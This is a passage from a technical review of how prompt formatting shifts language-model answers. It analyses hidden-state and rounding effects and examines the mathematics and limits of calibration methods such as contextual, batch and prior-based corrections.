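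Wang and colleagues found straight-line relations on two multiple-choice tests, with an R² of 0.73 to 0.97. But on those tests they defined the margin as the right option minus the best wrong one, which hides any shift toward one letter shared across questions. The near-zero intercepts therefore don't show that the added text left the model's letter preferences unchanged.

### Formatting changes in text-only models

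An added sentence is a much larger change than a new separator. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) provides the closest measurements for formatting, and its current version tests four open models from 2026. The models chose between two products, such as a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two, and Mohammadi directly measured the log-odds of A against B.

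Adding five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593, a change of 2 in the margin. Across all the numbers of line breaks tested, up to 200, its margin varied by 3.5. Gemma 4 31B's margin varied by 5.2, but its answer never changed because its probability of choosing the cheaper flight never rose above 0.001. Judged by its answers alone, this model would have seemed perfectly stable. For comparison, raising the price of the cheaper flight by $150 moved the margin of another model, Muse Glimmer, by 3.25.

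Mohammadi also combined ten small edits to the flight question, six of them pure formatting, in all 1,024 possible ways. Putting both options on one line raised Muse Glimmer's margin by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered it by 0.38 when the other nine were already in place. The ten separate effects add up to 2.0, but all ten edits together moved the margin by only about 0.5. At least for this question and model, adding up the effects of a format's parts doesn't give the effect of the whole format. Nearly all the published single-edit effects are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the model's scores were rounded, so the smallest changes may be imprecise.

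Formatting can also push many answers in the same direction. *What's the Difference?* (2025) asked a language model 500 questions about whether it agreed with opinions. The model disagreed in about half of its answers when the separator was a line break, and in 92 per cent when it was a double bar. At least 40 in every 100 answers must have changed from agreement to disagreement. This suggests a large shared shift, though the study compared written answers and not margins.

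*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured next-token logits in text-only models, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In nine of the 11 small models tested, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. However, a model's choice between answers A and B depends on the margin between their logits, so a template that raises both equally can have a large effect by this measure without changing the choice.

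A straight line may not fit every text-only model. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained short sequences of vectors that reverse a model's correct answers to logic questions when placed before the prompt. For two Qwen models, simple formulas based on the original margin and the right answer often predicted which answers would flip but not how far the margins would move. The formulas described Gemma 4 31B better. Chen trained these sequences to change answers, so their effects are not ordinary format noise.

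Measuring how much of a formatting effect calibration could remove would require the margins of many questions in the same two layouts, always measured in the same direction. None of these text-only studies reports a line fitted to such pairs, so the R² of 0.90 for LLaVA can't serve as an estimate for a change of punctuation.

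## Analyses of what happens inside the model

The same change of format can move one answer's probability a long way and another's hardly at all. Some of this unevenness comes only from the scale. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it moves 0.95 only to 0.98. A small change ε in the log-odds changes a probability p by about

p(1 − p) · ε

so the same push has about 25 times as much effect at 0.50 as at 0.99.

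Numerical errors show this pattern even when the prompt stays the same. Graphics processors round their sums slightly differently depending on what else they are running, which disturbs a model's probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these disturbances in four open models. The disturbances were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. Their size hardly varied within the middle range, although the formula predicts that they should be a little over a third as large at 0.1 as at 0.5. A constant disturbance in log-odds therefore explains why they shrink near 0 and 1, but not why they are nearly uniform in between.

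Working in log-odds removes the distortion caused by the probability scale, but it can't remove an interaction, in which the effect of a format depends on the content of the question. Suppose two questions both start at a probability of 0.60, and a new separator moves one to 0.80 and the other to 0.40. In log-odds the changes are +0.98 and −0.81. The changes would have opposite signs on any scale that keeps probabilities in order. Parts of a format can also interact with each other, as they did in Mohammadi's flight question, where the measurements were already in log-odds.

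### The mark a format leaves

At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The last token's hidden state in the final layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

Sclar and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify the prompt's format from this final hidden state, which consists of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-2-7B. For each of 31 tasks, they ran 1,000 questions in ten random formats and reduced each hidden state to its 100 principal components, the combinations of numbers that vary most. They trained the classifier on 800 hidden states per format and tested it on the other 200. Its accuracy was at least 98 per cent on every task.

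A format can be this easy to recognise and still have an unpredictable effect on the answers. The margin between answers A and B depends on the final hidden state h through

m = (w_A − w_B) · h

where w_A and w_B are the model's fixed output weights for the two tokens. If a format adds a vector d to the hidden state, the margin changes by (w_A − w_B) · d, so only the part of d that lies along w_A − w_B matters. Suppose a format moves every hidden state ten units in a direction that has no bearing on A versus B, and a random distance between −1 and 1 in the direction that does. A classifier would recognise the format every time from the ten units, but nobody could tell from this which answers would flip. Training also rewards a model for keeping track of the format, because a text in capitals usually continues in capitals.

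The mark has some connection with accuracy. When Sclar and colleagues gave the classifier only two principal components, it did better on tasks with a larger spread in accuracy. The correlation was 0.42 with one worked example in the prompt and 0.56 with five, which corresponds to 18 and 31 per cent of the variation in spread.

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, followed the connection through the layers. They wrote each question in eight formats by varying the capitals in field names, the space before them and the space after the separator. For each pair of formats, they counted the details that differed, measured the distance between the two hidden states and checked whether the model gave the same answer. These are the correlations for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the most predictive layer wherever hidden states are involved:

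| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of differing details and distance between hidden states | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Distance between hidden states and agreement of answers | −0.31 to −0.64 |
| Number of differing details and agreement of answers | −0.40 to −0.60 in 12 of 17 settings |

The correlations with distance peaked in the middle layers. Kang and colleagues interpret them as evidence that the format destabilises the hidden states, which then change the answer. The correlations are equally compatible with distance being a side effect of the format changes. A prompt with three altered details will probably lie farther from the original than a prompt with one, and will probably change more answers, even if the distance itself has no effect. Counting the altered details also predicted agreement about as well as measuring the hidden states did.

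The three details caused similar inconsistency on average (0.10 or 0.11). Their ranking in one task, model or prompting style correlated only weakly with their ranking in another (0.14 to 0.18), but chance alone will change the order of effects that are nearly equal.

In a similar test, three graduate students answered true-or-false questions in all eight formats. Two of them contradicted themselves on at most 1.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same dataset. The third student was inconsistent on 16.3 per cent, but this rose to 23.8 per cent when the format stayed the same all eight times, which suggests lapses of attention.

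Distances between hidden states are a poor way to compare different models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measured them in the final layer for 15 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The distance was smaller in the tuned version for nine pairs and larger for six, and cosine similarity sometimes gave the opposite result. The numbers in hidden states may differ in size between models, so this doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who compared formats within one model.

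### A straight-line estimate of the effect

Liu and Chu tried to calculate how far a displacement of the hidden state can move the output. They used a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at the same layer, Δh the difference between them, and y the next token, normally the correct answer. Then

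log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each number in h₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product can't be larger than the two lengths multiplied together:

|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖

The right-hand side is Liu and Chu's bound on prompt sensitivity. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. They also trained an image classifier, which mostly moved images of the same class closer together from layer to layer. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, and that this is why the prompts receive different probabilities.

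The mathematics doesn't fully support the conclusion, because a high upper bound permits a large change but doesn't guarantee one. The change reaches the bound only if the displacement points exactly along the gradient, and a random displacement in 3,000 dimensions would typically produce about 2 per cent of the bound. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one before measuring distances. They can't have done so for the language models, because two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart. Some of the growth in distance to 70 may therefore come from hidden states that get longer in later layers.

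Within each of four model families, models with a higher average bound did have a higher PromptSensiScore. This score is based on answers and measures how often, on average, a model gets a question right with one template but wrong with another. Each family contained only two or three models, so this is weak evidence for a general relationship.

A first-order expansion is reliable only while the gradient stays roughly constant between the two points. Liu and Chu justify dropping the higher-order terms by saying that equivalent prompts lie close together, but then report that these prompts move far apart. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.99 and a new format lowers its log-odds by 10. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds is only 0.01 at the starting point, so the expansion predicts that the log-probability will fall by 0.1, but it actually falls by 5.4. The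 "bound" is therefore an approximation that the true change can exceed many times over. A linear approximation of the log-odds would have been exact in this example. For hidden states in early layers, even log-odds don't guarantee a good fit, because all the later layers process the difference.

The way some of Liu and Chu's templates end may partly explain why the templates account for more of the variation in logits than the questions do. At least four of the 12 templates stop after the last option, without "Answer:" or a request for a letter. The next token may then start a sentence, which would lower the logits of all the option letters together. When Liu and Chu repeated the analysis with a wrong option as the token y, its log-probability changed about as much as the right option's. They report only the absolute size of the changes, so it is unclear whether the options' log-probabilities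 rose and fell together.

Their comparison of different edits is closer to ordinary format noise. Across the 11 models, typing errors usually displaced the hidden states most, followed by formatting slips (stray spaces, capitals and punctuation) and then paraphrases. A formatting slip could therefore disturb the model's internal state more than a change of words. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether replacing or rearranging words in the template has the larger effect.

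### Dividing a score among sets of words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* looks for the interaction between format and content directly. It starts from the log-odds of the correct answer against everything else, then hides words of the question and the options in every possible combination and records the score each time. The effect of a set of words is the part of the score that appears only when all of them are present. For the two words of the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, it is

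I = v(both) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

If these four scores are 2.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the words contribute 0.2 and 0.3 separately, and the pair contributes another 1.5, for the full score of 2.0. For larger sets of words, the formula continues with alternating signs. The paper also allows for effects that appear when any one of the words is present.

The contributions always add up to the score, but this would be true of any function of the words, even a table of random numbers, so it can't show that the model works by combining these sets. Better evidence is that the largest 3 to 5 per cent of the contributions reproduced the scores with little error.

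The paper applied this to 50 open models, using five templates that differed in capitals, doubled colons and the punctuation of option labels. When the answer changed between two templates, about half of the important contributions reversed sign, and at most 7 per cent stayed similar in both sign and size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important contributions changed substantially. The sensitivity score is the average relative change, from 0 if nothing changes to 2 if every contribution reverses sign. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. A contribution that kept its sign would have to change more than fourfold to score 1.27.

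| Comparison | Less sensitive | Score | More sensitive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | Llama-3-8B | 1.66 |
| Size | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.27 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 1.68 |
| Architecture | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (dense) | 1.48 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (mixture of experts) | 1.58 |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The paper suggests that changing the format may send the same question to different subnetworks, but it did not track the routing. The two Qwen3 models in the table use similar numbers of parameters per token. Worked examples also lowered sensitivity, and for most models the first example helped most.

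All four factors mainly stabilised contributions from small sets of words. Large sets were the most sensitive and improved least. This may be partly due to arithmetic, because the contribution of k words combines 2^k scores. If a change of format added an independent disturbance of size σ to each score, the disturbance in the contribution would be 2^(k/2) · σ, which is 2σ for two words but 32σ for ten. Real disturbances probably cancel to some extent, but contributions from large sets would look fragile even if complex reasoning played no part. Another weakness is that, for most of the Qwen models, hidden words were replaced with the token that marks the end of a text, so many scores come from inputs unlike any normal prompt.

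Kang and colleagues also found larger models more consistent, but their results differ on instruction tuning and worked examples. With four worked examples on CommonsenseQA, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent on 11 per cent of questions and the instruction-tuned version on 51 per cent. Without examples, the tuned version was inconsistent on only 10 per cent. Their prompts asked for a JSON object, and some formats changed the field names inside it, so unreadable replies may have contributed to the inconsistency. Instruction tuning and examples can evidently make a model's internal scores more consistent without doing the same for its written answers.

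### Experiments that intervene

The comparisons above show which quantities change together. To find out what causes a change, a researcher has to alter one part of the process and keep the rest the same.

Liu and Chu copied the hidden state of one prompt into the run of an equivalent prompt and let the model continue. Without this copying, the log-probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average. The gap fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three quarters. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

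The difference in hidden states is therefore a cause of the difference in output. This had to be true to some degree, because a prompt can affect the answer only through the hidden states. If the experiment had copied the states of every token, the gap would have been zero. It presumably copied only some, so later layers could still read the rest of the original prompt. The experiment also doesn't confirm the bound's implication that the length of the displacement is what matters, because copying removes its length and direction together. Moving the hidden state equally far in a random direction would help to separate the two.

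*Mind the Gap* kept the text the same and changed only the boundaries between tokens. In one condition, the prompt ended with "Answer:" and a separate space, and the evaluator looked up the probability of the letter alone. In the other, the space was part of the letter's token. This second method raised accuracy on MMLU for all 15 models, significantly for 13 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.5 to 63.9 per cent and expected calibration error fell from 2.6 to 0.5 per cent. The leading model also changed, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B, which gained over 11 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

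With numbers as option labels, Llama's tokenizer splits off the space under both conventions, so accuracy had to be the same, and it was 62.2 per cent for each. This is good evidence that token boundaries can cause format noise. It doesn't explain why, but the version with the space joined to the label is the tokenizer's default, and the models have probably seen it far more often in training. When Llama reasoned before answering, the difference in accuracy shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

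Rounding is another cause that researchers can remove. Most models run in BF16, a number format precise to only two or three digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same prompts with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations. In the more precise FP32 format, the standard deviation was zero. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes much shorter replies, it fell from 1.92 points to zero.

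One of their examples shows how this happens. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "know" had 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. The difference between their logits fell from 0.125 to almost zero. BF16 can only represent numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of one eighth, so a single rounding step in one logit of that size would account for the change. The same step size may explain why so many of Mohammadi's measured effects were multiples of one eighth.

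Such a small rounding error can change a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, but a long chain of reasoning contains many near-ties, and one different token can change the rest of the reply. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware, not the format, so they did not measure how much format noise would remain in FP32. Rounding probably causes only a small part of the format noise in single answers. In Mohammadi's test, five blank lines moved Gemma 4 12B's margin by 2, which is 16 times the rounding step in this example.

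## Calibration methods and their mathematical limits

Calibration adjusts a model's answer probabilities without changing the model's internals. It estimates how far the prompt shifts those probabilities toward certain answers, then removes the shift. The estimate can come from a dummy input, a batch of real questions, the same question with its options rearranged, or labeled examples.

### Estimates from dummy inputs

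Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a dummy input. They had traced much of GPT-3's instability to three biases, towards answers that were frequent in the worked examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. When the worked examples were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model classified nearly 90 per cent of new reviews as negative. On a balanced test with 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

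To measure the combined bias of a prompt, they put "N/A" where the review would go. A model without bias would call this 50 per cent positive, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 per cent. The method divides each answer's probability by the probability it gets from the content-free input, then picks the answer with the highest result:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | "N/A")

With two answers, dividing each answer's probability by its content-free probability only moves the cut-off. Let p be the probability of "Positive" for a real review and q its probability for "N/A". "Positive" wins if p / q is larger than (1 − p) / (1 − q), which simplifies to p > q. The cut-off is therefore q, here 61.8 per cent. If GPT-3 gave a review a 58 per cent probability of "Positive", calibration would lower it to 46 per cent and change the label to "Negative".

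The method measures the dummy input's margin and treats it as the shared shift b_f. This assumes that the dummy has a margin of zero in the reference format. Even then, the measurement is b_f + e_f(dummy), so the correction for every question includes the dummy's own residual, e_f(dummy). Averaging over several dummies reduces this error. On SST-2, a test of movie reviews, GPT-3's accuracy was 66.5 per cent without calibration and between 72.9 and 74.5 per cent with "N/A", a mask marker or an empty string as the dummy. Averaging all three raised it to 79.0 per cent. Some single dummies did just as well, including a string of random letters, but the word "the" gave only 69.1 per cent.

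Calibration produced large gains in accuracy for the models of 2021. Without worked examples, the largest GPT-3 rose from 43.9 to 73.9 per cent on a test of news topics, and GPT-2 rose from 44.0 to 60.0. Zhao and colleagues put their largest gain at 30 percentage points, although their results table contains larger ones, such as a rise from 22.0 to 59.7 per cent on the 14-topic test. Calibration made little difference where GPT-3 was already accurate, as on SST-2 with eight worked examples, where it went from 95.6 to 95.3 per cent. Across 15 prompt formats for SST-2, some of which renamed the answers, calibration raised both the average and the lowest accuracy and reduced the variation.

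The subject matter of a task can bias a model's answers, and calibrating with "N/A" does not measure that bias. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave the model GPT-J random English words and asked whether they were hateful or neutral, and it had no preference. When they drew the random words from a dataset of tweets for testing hate-speech detection, the probability of "hate" rose to 0.95, even though that dataset's two classes are nearly balanced.

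Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore builds its dummies from the task's own vocabulary. It draws words at random from the unlabeled texts until it has a dummy of average length, repeats this M = 20 times and averages the resulting probabilities:

P̄(y) = (1/M) Σ_j P(y | random text j)

The new method then divides by P̄(y) as before. On three tests with tweets, GPT-J's macro-F1 (the average of F1 over the classes) was 50.8 per cent without calibration, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with the new method. Without worked examples, the uncalibrated score was 56.0. Contextual calibration lowered it to 30.9, and the new method raised it to 65.9.

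However, random words from the task can contain real evidence, and the method can't separate a true base rate from a misleading association. If 95 per cent of the tweets had been hateful, a 0.95 probability of "hate" would have been a fair guess about a random tweet, and dividing by it would have discarded useful information.

### Why "N/A" has content in entailment tasks

In an entailment task, the model decides whether one text follows from another. In QNLI, for example, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A content-free prompt for such a task needs two dummy texts, as in "Question: N/A, Answer: N/A". Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that this pair pushes the model toward "entailment", probably because the two texts are identical. Even without content, a match between the texts is the kind of evidence the task depends on.

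The correction then treats this evidence as bias. If the dummy pair got a probability of 0.90 for "entailment", the cut-off would move to 0.90, and the model would reject most of the sentences that do answer the question. Random words don't solve the problem, because the model can also classify a random question and a random sentence as related or unrelated, especially after worked examples.

Zhou and colleagues compared four methods on 13 language tests, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and one worked example per class. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five choices of worked examples.

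| Method | Small model, all tests | Small model, QNLI | Large model, all tests | Large model, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 81.2 | 75.2 | 64.7 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 56.9 | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Domain-context | 65.0 | 65.6 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| Prototypical | 67.7 | 69.8 | 76.1 | 61.0 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 87.9 |

Contextual calibration lowered the small model's QNLI score by 24 points but raised the large model's by 5, so a dummy input that helps one model can hurt another. The team that designed the winning method ran the comparison, and many of the tests use paired texts, where dummy inputs work least well.

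### Estimates from real questions

Real questions avoid the problem of finding a neutral dummy. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) assumes that questions with the same correct answer produce similar probabilities and therefore form a cluster. It describes each cluster by a Gaussian, or bell curve, so that the outputs X for a task with N answers follow

P(X) = Σ_n α_n · Gaussian(X; μ_n, Σ_n)

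where α_n is a cluster's share of the questions, μ_n its centre and Σ_n its spread in each direction. The method fits these values to unlabeled questions by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which cluster each question belongs to and recalculating the clusters. It then assigns a label to each cluster and gives a new question the label of the cluster whose curve is highest at that point.

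With two answers and equally wide clusters, the cut-off lies halfway between the centres. With unequal widths there are two cut-offs, because the wider curve is higher at both extremes. For example, if the "no" cluster is centred at a margin of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the "yes" cluster is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 3, the rule answers "yes" above 0.5 but also below −3, where the margin most strongly favours "no". Zhou and colleagues report that such flexible boundaries tend to overfit. The method needed more than 500 unlabeled questions before its accuracy settled, and with the large PaLM 2 it lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 90.0 to 64.4 per cent.

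Batch calibration, their own proposal, estimates only one number per answer, its average probability over M unlabeled questions:

P̄(y) = (1/M) Σ_i P(y | x_i)

The method subtracts each answer's average probability across the batch from its probability on a new question, then picks the answer with the highest result. The program can update the average as questions arrive, and about ten questions were enough for good accuracy. With two answers, let p be the probability of "yes" and p̄ its batch mean. The method picks "yes" if p − p̄ is larger than (1 − p) − (1 − p̄), which simplifies to p > p̄.

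Zhou and colleagues describe contextual calibration as rotating the boundary between two answers and batch calibration as shifting it. This difference matters only when the two answers' scores can vary independently. If the scores must add up to one, each boundary is a single cut-off on p, and the methods differ only in where they put it.

For two formats applied to the same questions, batch calibration has an attractive property if it averages log-odds instead of probabilities. Subtracting the mean from both sides of the equation for a format's effect gives

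m_f(x) − mean(m_f) = a_f · (m(x) − mean(m)) + e_f(x) − mean(e_f)

Batch calibration removes the shift b_f, and a positive a_f can't change a sign. Without residuals, every format would therefore give the same answers, without needing paired margins to estimate a_f and b_f. But those answers use mean(m) as the cut-off, which can be far from the right one.

### When one answer is more common

The batch mean is a good cut-off only if the correct answers are roughly balanced. Suppose the probability a model gives to A is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0 when A is correct, and between 0 and 0.4 when B is correct. The ordinary cut-off of 0.5 gets every question right, so there is no bias to remove.

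The two groups have means of 0.8 and 0.2. If they are equally common, the batch mean is 0.50, and accuracy stays at 100 per cent. If 90 per cent of the questions belong to class A, the mean is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. All the B questions are still right, but only the 65 per cent of A questions with scores between 0.74 and 1.0 are. Overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 100 = 68.5 per cent.

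| Share of class A | Cut-off (batch mean) | Accuracy after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 67% | 0.60 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.62 | 96.5% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.74 | 68.5% |
| 99% | 0.79 | 52% |

Batch calibration does no harm here as long as class A makes up between one third and two thirds of the questions, because the mean then falls in the gap between the groups. Averaging log-odds would be worse when class A makes up 90 per cent of the questions, giving a cut-off of 0.79 and an accuracy of 56 per cent. All formats might then agree perfectly because they make the same mistakes.

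A mean of 0.74 can come from a biased prompt and balanced questions or from an unbiased prompt and many A questions. The two cases need different corrections, and no amount of unlabeled data makes it possible to tell them apart from the mean alone. The shape of the distribution can help. In this example, prototypical calibration compares the heights of the curves without weighting them by α_n, so it would put the cut-off at 0.5 whatever the class shares, provided its fit recovered the two groups.

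A few labels also solve the problem. In a variant of batch calibration for labeled data, Zhou and colleagues subtract γ times the average and choose the strength γ that gives the best accuracy on labeled questions. With two answers, the cut-off becomes

0.5 + γ · (p̄ − 0.5)

so γ = 0 means no calibration and γ = 1 means the full correction. At 90 per cent class A, any γ up to about 0.4 would keep accuracy at 100 per cent. On the 13 tests, the variant raised the small PaLM 2's average from 74.3 to 75.3 per cent.

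### Bias toward option labels

In multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D stand for different answers each time, so rearranging the options can separate a model's preference for a letter from its preference for an answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that the preference for letters can be strong. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1 per cent on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2 per cent when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41.2 per cent when every one was moved to D.

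The size of this bias depends on the format. For GPT-3.5, Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with plain capital letters, 8.1 with letters in brackets, 3.8 with numbers and 1.0 without labels. An estimate of the bias made with one style of label may therefore be wrong for another.

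Their method, PriDe (short for debiasing with prior estimation), assumes that the probability of a label is the product of two parts:

P(label i | order) = P_prior(label i) · P_content(option at label i) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The program asks the same question n times, rotating its n options so that every option appears once under every label. It then averages the log-probabilities of each label. Since each label has met all the options once, the content part adds the same amount to every label's average, and the differences between the averages come from the prior alone:

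P_prior(label i) ∝ exp( (1/n) Σ_order log P(label i | order) )

For example, suppose a question has two options. Let c be the model's preference for the first option's content and t its preference for the letter A, both in log-odds. The log-odds of A against B are t + c in the original order and t − c after the options are swapped. If the measurements are 0.9 and −0.1, the letter bias t is half their sum, 0.4, and the content preference c is half their difference, 0.5.

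Rotating the options of every question would multiply the number of model calls by n, so PriDe does this for about 5 per cent of the questions, averages their priors and divides the probabilities of the other questions by that average. With four options, this takes 1.15 model calls per question. The method doesn't require correct answers, and an unequal mix of correct letters doesn't bias the estimate, because the rotation puts each question's correct answer under every letter.

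The formula holds only if reordering the options doesn't change the model's preference for their content, and if its preference for letters depends only on the question. Applying the average prior to the remaining questions also assumes that the letter preference is much the same for all questions. In the experiments, priors estimated on one subject area reduced the bias in others but slightly lowered accuracy when the areas were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) still uses PriDe as a baseline for a method that retrains the model.

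*One Bias Score, Two Factors* tested how many flips such a correction prevents, using 41 models and 12 benchmarks. The paper first shows that a common measure of letter bias mixes two things. If every option appears equally often under every letter, then

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the flipping answers

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares, and the flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes with the order. A question that keeps the same option lands once on every letter, so only flipping questions can make the shares uneven.

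Dividing by a prior, which corrects for a letter preference common to all questions, roughly halved the effect of the correct answer's letter on accuracy but removed almost none of the flips. Most flips must therefore depend on how a particular question interacts with the order of its options. Asking each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and combining the probabilities removed about a third of the flips.

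### What no increasing correction can repair

The residual limits every method that uses only a question's margin in one format. For a yes-or-no task, let g be any increasing function, so a higher margin always gets a higher corrected value. The function could add a constant, multiply by a positive number, or follow a far more complicated curve. The corrected model answers "yes" if g(m_f(x)) is above zero.

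Suppose that question x should get "yes" and question z should get "no", but the format has given z the higher margin:

m_f(x) < m_f(z)

Because g is increasing, g(m_f(x)) < g(m_f(z)). If the corrected model answers "yes" to x, then 0 < g(m_f(x)) < g(m_f(z)), so it also answers "yes" to z, which is wrong. If it answers "no" to x, that answer is wrong. Every choice of g therefore leaves at least one of the two answers wrong. If a format produces k such pairs with no question in common, at least k errors remain after the best possible correction.

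The proof holds whether "should" refers to the correct answers or to those in a reference format. Reordering does no harm among questions that share the same answer, since no cut-off has to separate them. The limit does not apply to rules that are not increasing, such as prototypical calibration with its two cut-offs. But those rules still treat all questions with the same margin alike, so they can correct a reordered pair only if the error happens to follow a pattern in the size of the margin.

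Researchers can measure this limit before choosing a method by computing the AUC, the chance that a random question whose correct answer is "yes" has a higher margin than a random question whose correct answer is "no". A correction that keeps the margins in the same order can't change the AUC. If a model's AUC on a set of labeled questions is 0.95 in one format and 0.85 in another, the second format ranks the questions less accurately, and moving the cut-off can't fix the ranking.

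A single cut-off no longer describes calibration when there are three or more answers. For example, a program might divide the model's probabilities for A, B and C by estimated priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Question | Original probabilities (A, B, C) | Corrected probabilities (A, B, C) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.36, 0.07, 0.57 | A becomes C |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.26 | A stays A |

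Question 1 had the higher probability of A, but calibration changes its answer from A because the prior had lowered the probability of its main alternative. Calibration can therefore change how questions rank by the probability of a single answer.

Dividing by a prior adds the same constant to the log-odds of A against C for every question, so it can't change how the questions rank by those log-odds. If the correct answer is A for question x and C for question z, but x has the lower log-odds of A against C, then any constant that lets A beat C on x also lets A beat C on z. No prior can therefore correct both questions, and the proof for two answers applies to every pair of answers.

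The choice between dividing by the prior and subtracting it also starts to matter. If answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13 and priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, dividing makes C the winner and subtracting makes it A. Zhou and colleagues treat the two operations as equivalent, which is true only if one subtracts logarithms.

### Corrections fitted to labeled examples

A model can also be so wrong on a task that even the best cut-off helps little. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2026; first posted May 2025) illustrates this with a two-answer task on which a model is right 30 per cent of the time. Moving the cut-off raises accuracy to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, but moving it and swapping the two answers raises accuracy to 80 per cent.

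Their method chooses one answer as a reference and lets m_c be the log-odds of answer c against it. For each other answer, it fits a slope and an intercept:

L_c(x) = w_c · m_c(x) + b_c

Contextual, domain-context and batch calibration all amount to fixing the slope w_c at 1 and estimating only the intercept b_c. A negative slope reverses the model's preference between an answer and the reference.

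Fitting the slopes requires labels, which come from the worked examples already in the prompt. With four examples, the program can put two in a shorter prompt, ask the model about the other two, and compare its answers with their labels. Repeating this with different pairs and orders gives up to 24 measurements, though from only four texts. To prevent overfitting, the method penalises corrections that give different answers for the same text in different prompts. It also limits how far the slopes and intercepts can move from the values that leave the model's answers unchanged.

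Across nine tests, three models and prompts with 4, 8 or 16 examples, the method raised macro-F1 by an average of 11.1 points over no calibration and 7.1 points over batch calibration. On SST-5, where reviews fall into five classes from very negative to very positive, it raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy with eight-example prompts from 24 to 44 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the other methods.

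Gundem and colleagues attribute this improvement to reversed preferences. For "negative" against "very negative", the fitted slope averaged −0.19 and the intercept −1.29. The correction therefore chooses "negative" only if the original log-odds are below −6.8, meaning the model gave "very negative" about 900 times the probability of "negative". In practice, this would hardly ever happen, regardless of the review. The correction is closer to suppressing one answer than to reversing the model's preferences, although averages over five runs may hide runs that behaved differently. Better intercepts also explain part of the overall gain, because a version with all slopes fixed at 1 still beat the older methods.

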